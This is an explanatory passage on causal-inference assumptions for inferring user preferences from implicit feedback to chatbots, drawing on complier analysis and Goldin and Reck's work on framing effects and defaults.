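In the original example, the copying rate was 30 per cent for the better answer and 12 per cent for the worse one. Assuming monotonicity, 12 per cent of users were always-reactors, 18 per cent were quality-tracking reactors and 70 per cent were never-reactors. The results would also fit if all users were alike and each had these chances of copying the two answers. Watching the same users for longer would not show which description is right, because someone who believes reactions are fixed can always reply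 that a user belonged to a different group on each occasion.

Much of the earlier reasoning needs only the chances that users copy each answer. On average, 1,000 users still make 180 more copies of the better answer than of the worse one. If users were equally likely to see either answer, a copy still raises the probability that the answer is the better one from 50 to 71 per cent. ImplicitRM also still applies, because its preference and readiness are already probabilities. Readiness can be the chance that a satisfied user copies the answer on a given day. Separating preference from readiness remains just as difficult.

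Monotonicity becomes easier to believe when it applies to the chance of copying. Suppose the Monday user has a 50 per cent chance of copying the working formula and a 20 per cent chance of copying a faulty one. If the two reactions are independent, there is a 10 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.2) that the user is a contrarian reactor, who would copy the faulty formula but not the working one. This violates the original assumption. The replacement assumes only that a better answer never *lowers* anyone's chance of copying, and this user satisfies it.

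The claim that 60 per cent of the copies of the better answer depended on its quality does not survive if users' reactions are random. Suppose every user has a 30 per cent chance of copying the better answer and a 12 per cent chance of copying the worse one, and one of them has just copied the better answer. To say whether this user would have copied the worse one, we have to imagine how the random part of the reaction would have turned out. If a single mood governs both reactions, so that anyone in the mood to copy the worse answer would also copy the better one, then 12 in every 30 users who copied the better answer would have copied the worse one, and 60 per cent of the copies depended on quality. If the reaction to the worse answer would have been drawn independently, only 12 per cent of them would have copied it, and 88 per cent of the copies depended on quality. Monotonicity and independence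 gave the same two figures earlier, when the question was which assumption described users correctly. If reactions are entirely random, there may be no fact for either assumption to describe.

If there are no fixed compliers, the formula for the complier average effect stays the same, but its meaning changes. In the earlier drug example, an offer raised the share of patients taking the drug by 20 percentage points and the share who recovered by 10 points, so the drug's effect on compliers was 50 points. Suppose instead that the offer raises every patient's chance of taking the drug, by 10 points for the half who are hesitant and by 30 points for the half who are eager.

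| | Rise in chance of taking the drug | Effect of the drug on recovery | Contribution to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant half | 10 points | 20 points | 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1 point |
| Eager half | 30 points | 60 points | 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 9 points |

The offer again raises recovery by 10 points and drug-taking by 20, so the ratio is again 50 points. But the drug's average effect on all patients is 40 points. The ratio is higher because it gives the eager patients three times as much weight. Lin proves that the usual formula yields such a weighted average whenever the offer doesn't lower anyone's chance of taking the drug and affects recovery only through the drug. Likewise, the estimate from inviting users to rate is the share of satisfied users, weighted towards those whose chance of rating increases most with an invitation.

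Small and colleagues obtained a similar result for a different problem, in which a person's group is unclear even though everyone behaves predictably. Researchers who compare two kinds of painkiller sometimes use the doctor's previous prescription as an instrument. Suppose Dr X would give a patient, Dave, the newer kind and Dr Y would give him the older kind. If Dr X's previous patient also got the newer kind and Dr Y's previous patient got the older kind, Dave's treatment matches the instrument whichever doctor he sees, so he is a complier. If those two patients had needed the opposite drugs, Dave would be a defier, although nothing about him or either doctor would be different.

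A developer comparing a stronger chatbot with a weaker one has this problem too, since each chatbot words its answers differently every time. A user who likes short answers may copy only the stronger chatbot's answer on one occasion and only the weaker one's on another. Small and colleagues require only that compliers outnumber defiers among people of the same type. The formula then gives an average weighted towards the types of people whom the instrument influences most.

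### Better by whose standard

Replacing groups with probabilities does not resolve the other assumption, that users prefer the better answer. A quality-tracking reactor copies only the answer that somebody else has called better. Suppose answer A to a medical question is accurate and long, while answer B is short and leaves out some exceptions. 35 per cent of users would copy only A, and 25 per cent would copy only B. If expert reviewers rank the answers by accuracy, 35 per cent of users are quality-tracking and 25 per cent are contrarian. If the company then decides that good answers are brief, 25 per cent are quality-tracking and 35 per cent are contrarian, although no user has behaved differently.

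The group names therefore describe whether users agree with the person who ranked the answers. They agree when both want the same thing, such as a formula that works. Otherwise, a developer who trusts only quality-tracking reactors is reasoning in a circle, because every reaction left after discarding the contrarian ones favours the answer the reviewers had already chosen. A reward model trained on these reactions learns the reviewers' ranking, which the developer could have had without any users. The new information came from the 25 per cent who copied only B.

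The developer still has to interpret why these people copied the answer. Some may have wanted a short answer, and others may have overlooked the missing exceptions. In either case they reacted to a difference between the answers, and the developer can't identify that difference by calling them contrarian.

ImplicitRM defines preference as the user's own satisfaction, which avoids circularity in principle. But its tests measure accuracy by agreement with the people and models that scored the answers.

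### People whose choices stay the same

Economists who study defaults draw the opposite conclusion from a changed choice. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018 working paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020), Goldin and Reck examine decisions that change with the frame, their term for a feature people should not care about, such as which option is the default or comes first on a list. In their analysis, only people who choose the same option under every frame reveal what they prefer.

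In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. If customers have to opt in, 40 per cent give permission. If they have to opt out, 65 per cent do. Neither figure alone shows how many customers want to share their data. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- *Frame separability*: the frame doesn't affect which option a person prefers.
- *Frame exogeneity*: who sees which frame has nothing to do with how they would choose, which random assignment guarantees.
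- *The consistency principle*: anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- *Frame monotonicity*: if the frame changes people's choices, it changes all of them in the same direction.

Frame monotonicity has the same mathematical form as monotonicity for copying. Write F(1) = 1 if a customer gives permission under the opt-out policy and F(0) = 1 if the customer does so under the opt-in policy, and 0 otherwise. The assumption is that F(1) ≥ F(0) for everyone. It rules out rebels who share their data only when sharing is not the default. The two rates then give the following shares:

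| Opt-in policy | Opt-out policy | Share of customers | What they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares data | Shares data | 40% | sharing |
| Keeps data private | Keeps data private | 35% | privacy |
| Keeps data private | Shares data | 25% | not revealed |
| Shares data | Keeps data private | 0% | – |

So 75 per cent of customers choose consistently, and 53 per cent of them (40/75) prefer to share. Among all customers, the proportion who prefer to share is between 40 and 65 per cent, depending on what the 25 per cent who follow the default want.

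If rebels exist, the method counts them as both consistent sharers and consistent refusers. With 10 per cent rebels, only 30 per cent of customers consistently share and 25 per cent consistently refuse, so 30/55, or 55 per cent, of consistent customers prefer sharing. Rebels always move the estimate towards one half, so without frame monotonicity the true figure is between 53 and 100 per cent. For the whole population, the range is 5 to 100 per cent.

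Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Enrolment rose from 49.1 to 85.9 per cent. A fall in any subgroup would have refuted frame monotonicity, but they found none in the subgroups they examined. Under their assumptions, 63.2 per cent of employees were consistent, meaning that the default did not affect their choice, and 77.7 per cent of these wanted to enrol. The preferences of the others are harder to assess. If they have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same income, age, sex and race, about 71 per cent of them wanted to enrol. A model in which people follow the default because the decision matters little to them gives 56 per cent.

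Researchers can learn more about such people by helping them to choose carefully. Suppose customers with more time to decide give permission 45 per cent of the time under the opt-in policy and 50 per cent under the opt-out policy. The proportion of customers who choose consistently rises from 75 to 95 per cent (45 who share under both policies plus 50 who refuse under both), and the proportion who consistently share rises from 40 to 45 per cent. Of the 20 per cent who choose consistently only when they have more time, a quarter therefore prefer sharing. Most of the customers who were consistent at first wanted to share their data, but most of the larger consistent group do not. A chatbot developer who listens only to people who choose carefully without help may similarly misjudge what most users prefer.

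### Why both conclusions can be right

Whether a changed reaction is evidence of preference depends on whether the person cares about the feature that the experimenter varies. A user who wants a formula cares whether it works, so copying only the working one is evidence of preference, while copying both or neither is not. A customer who cares about privacy has no reason to want a different outcome because a box was already ticked. If their choice changes with the tick, the tick must have influenced them in some other way, so with defaults it is the unchanged choice that counts as evidence of preference.

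Goldin and Reck give an example of a feature that is not a frame. Someone chooses hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and the reverse in summer. Both choices make sense because the season changes which one the person would enjoy more. For the user who copied a formula on Monday but not on Tuesday, the day could be either a relevant feature like the season or a frame. If Monday's copy was still in the file, the day mattered, and both reactions express the same sensible preference. If the day made no difference to what the user wanted, it was a frame, and the two reactions don't reveal whether the user wanted to copy the formula.

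By Goldin and Reck's reasoning, an always-reactor reveals a preference about copying in general. A person who copies both the working formula and the faulty one seems to want some text to paste rather than none. Because they react the same way to both, their reaction doesn't show which text they prefer, which is what the developer wants to know.

A developer can use both kinds of reasoning in one experiment. Suppose users see answers A and B side by side and pick one, and a coin flip decides which is on the left. They pick A 70 per cent of the time when it is on the left and 45 per cent of the time when it is on the right. If position doesn't affect anyone's preference and never draws anyone to the answer on the right, 45 per cent of users consistently choose A, 30 per cent consistently choose B, and 25 per cent pick whichever answer is on the left. Of the consistent users, 60 per cent prefer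 A.

The developer can't identify all of these users, since each choice happens under only one arrangement. But anyone who picks the answer on the right has gone against the frame and must be consistent. Because the coin flip puts A and B on the right equally often, these choices are a representative sample of the consistent users, and 45 out of every 75 favour A. Training on them alone would remove the effect of position but discard more than half the data. It would also leave out the wishes of people who always take the answer on the left.

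Position is an easy case for frame separability, but people may have a reason to follow even a default. Employees might enrol in a pension because they take the default as advice from their employer. Goldin and Reck doubt this happened at the company they studied, because employees it had not enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the new default rate. Chatbot users might similarly believe that the company puts its better answer on the left. Choosing the left answer would then be a reasonable way to get a good one, and frame separability would fail.

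Length, tone and layout are harder to classify. A person reading on a phone may really want a short answer, while someone else takes length as a sign of effort without reading to the end. Suppose the developer adds a paragraph and two readers switch to the longer answer, one because they valued the paragraph and the other because its size impressed them. Their copying records are the same, so the developer has to find out whether the feature matters to these users, for example by asking them after they have had time to read both versions.

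### Consistent choices that people regret

Someone can also choose the same thing under every frame and still be mistaken. Goldin and Reck show this with people who care too much about the present. Such a person chooses between an amount y₀ today and a larger amount y₁ a month from now. Let δ be the ordinary monthly discount for waiting and β an extra discount on everything that doesn't happen today. The person waits only if

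y₀/y₁ < βδ,

but by their own long-term standard they should wait if y₀/y₁ < δ. With δ = 0.95 and β = 0.7, the limits are 0.665 and 0.95. Offered $80 today or $100 next month, the person takes the $80, because 0.80 is above 0.665, although in the long run they would prefer the $100. If they actively consider both options, they make the same choice whichever is the default. The consistency principle fails, and an analyst who varied only the default would conclude that this person prefers the $80.

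A student who asks a chatbot for homework help may have the same problem. The student copies a complete solution and ignores a hint, whichever comes first, and regrets it during the exam. If reviewers rank answers by completeness, the student is a quality-tracking reactor. An economist who varied the order of the answers would also find the student's choices consistent. Both methods would lead the developer to train the chatbot to write more complete solutions.

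Goldin and Reck's remedy is to vary the source of the bias as well, which for the student is the time of the decision. The developer could ask some students on Sunday whether they want hints or solutions during the coming week, and let others decide when they are stuck on Wednesday. Suppose 60 per cent choose hints on Sunday and 25 per cent on Wednesday, and nobody would choose hints only on Wednesday. Then 25 per cent want hints on both days, 40 per cent want solutions on both days, and 35 per cent want hints only in advance. Treating the day as a frame, the developer learns the preferences of the 65 per cent who would choose the same on both days. For the other 35 per cent, the developer has to decide whether Sunday's or Wednesday's choice should count. Goldin and Reck allow that one could judge people's welfare by either the short-term or the long-term view, and the developer can't tell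 from copying records which is right.
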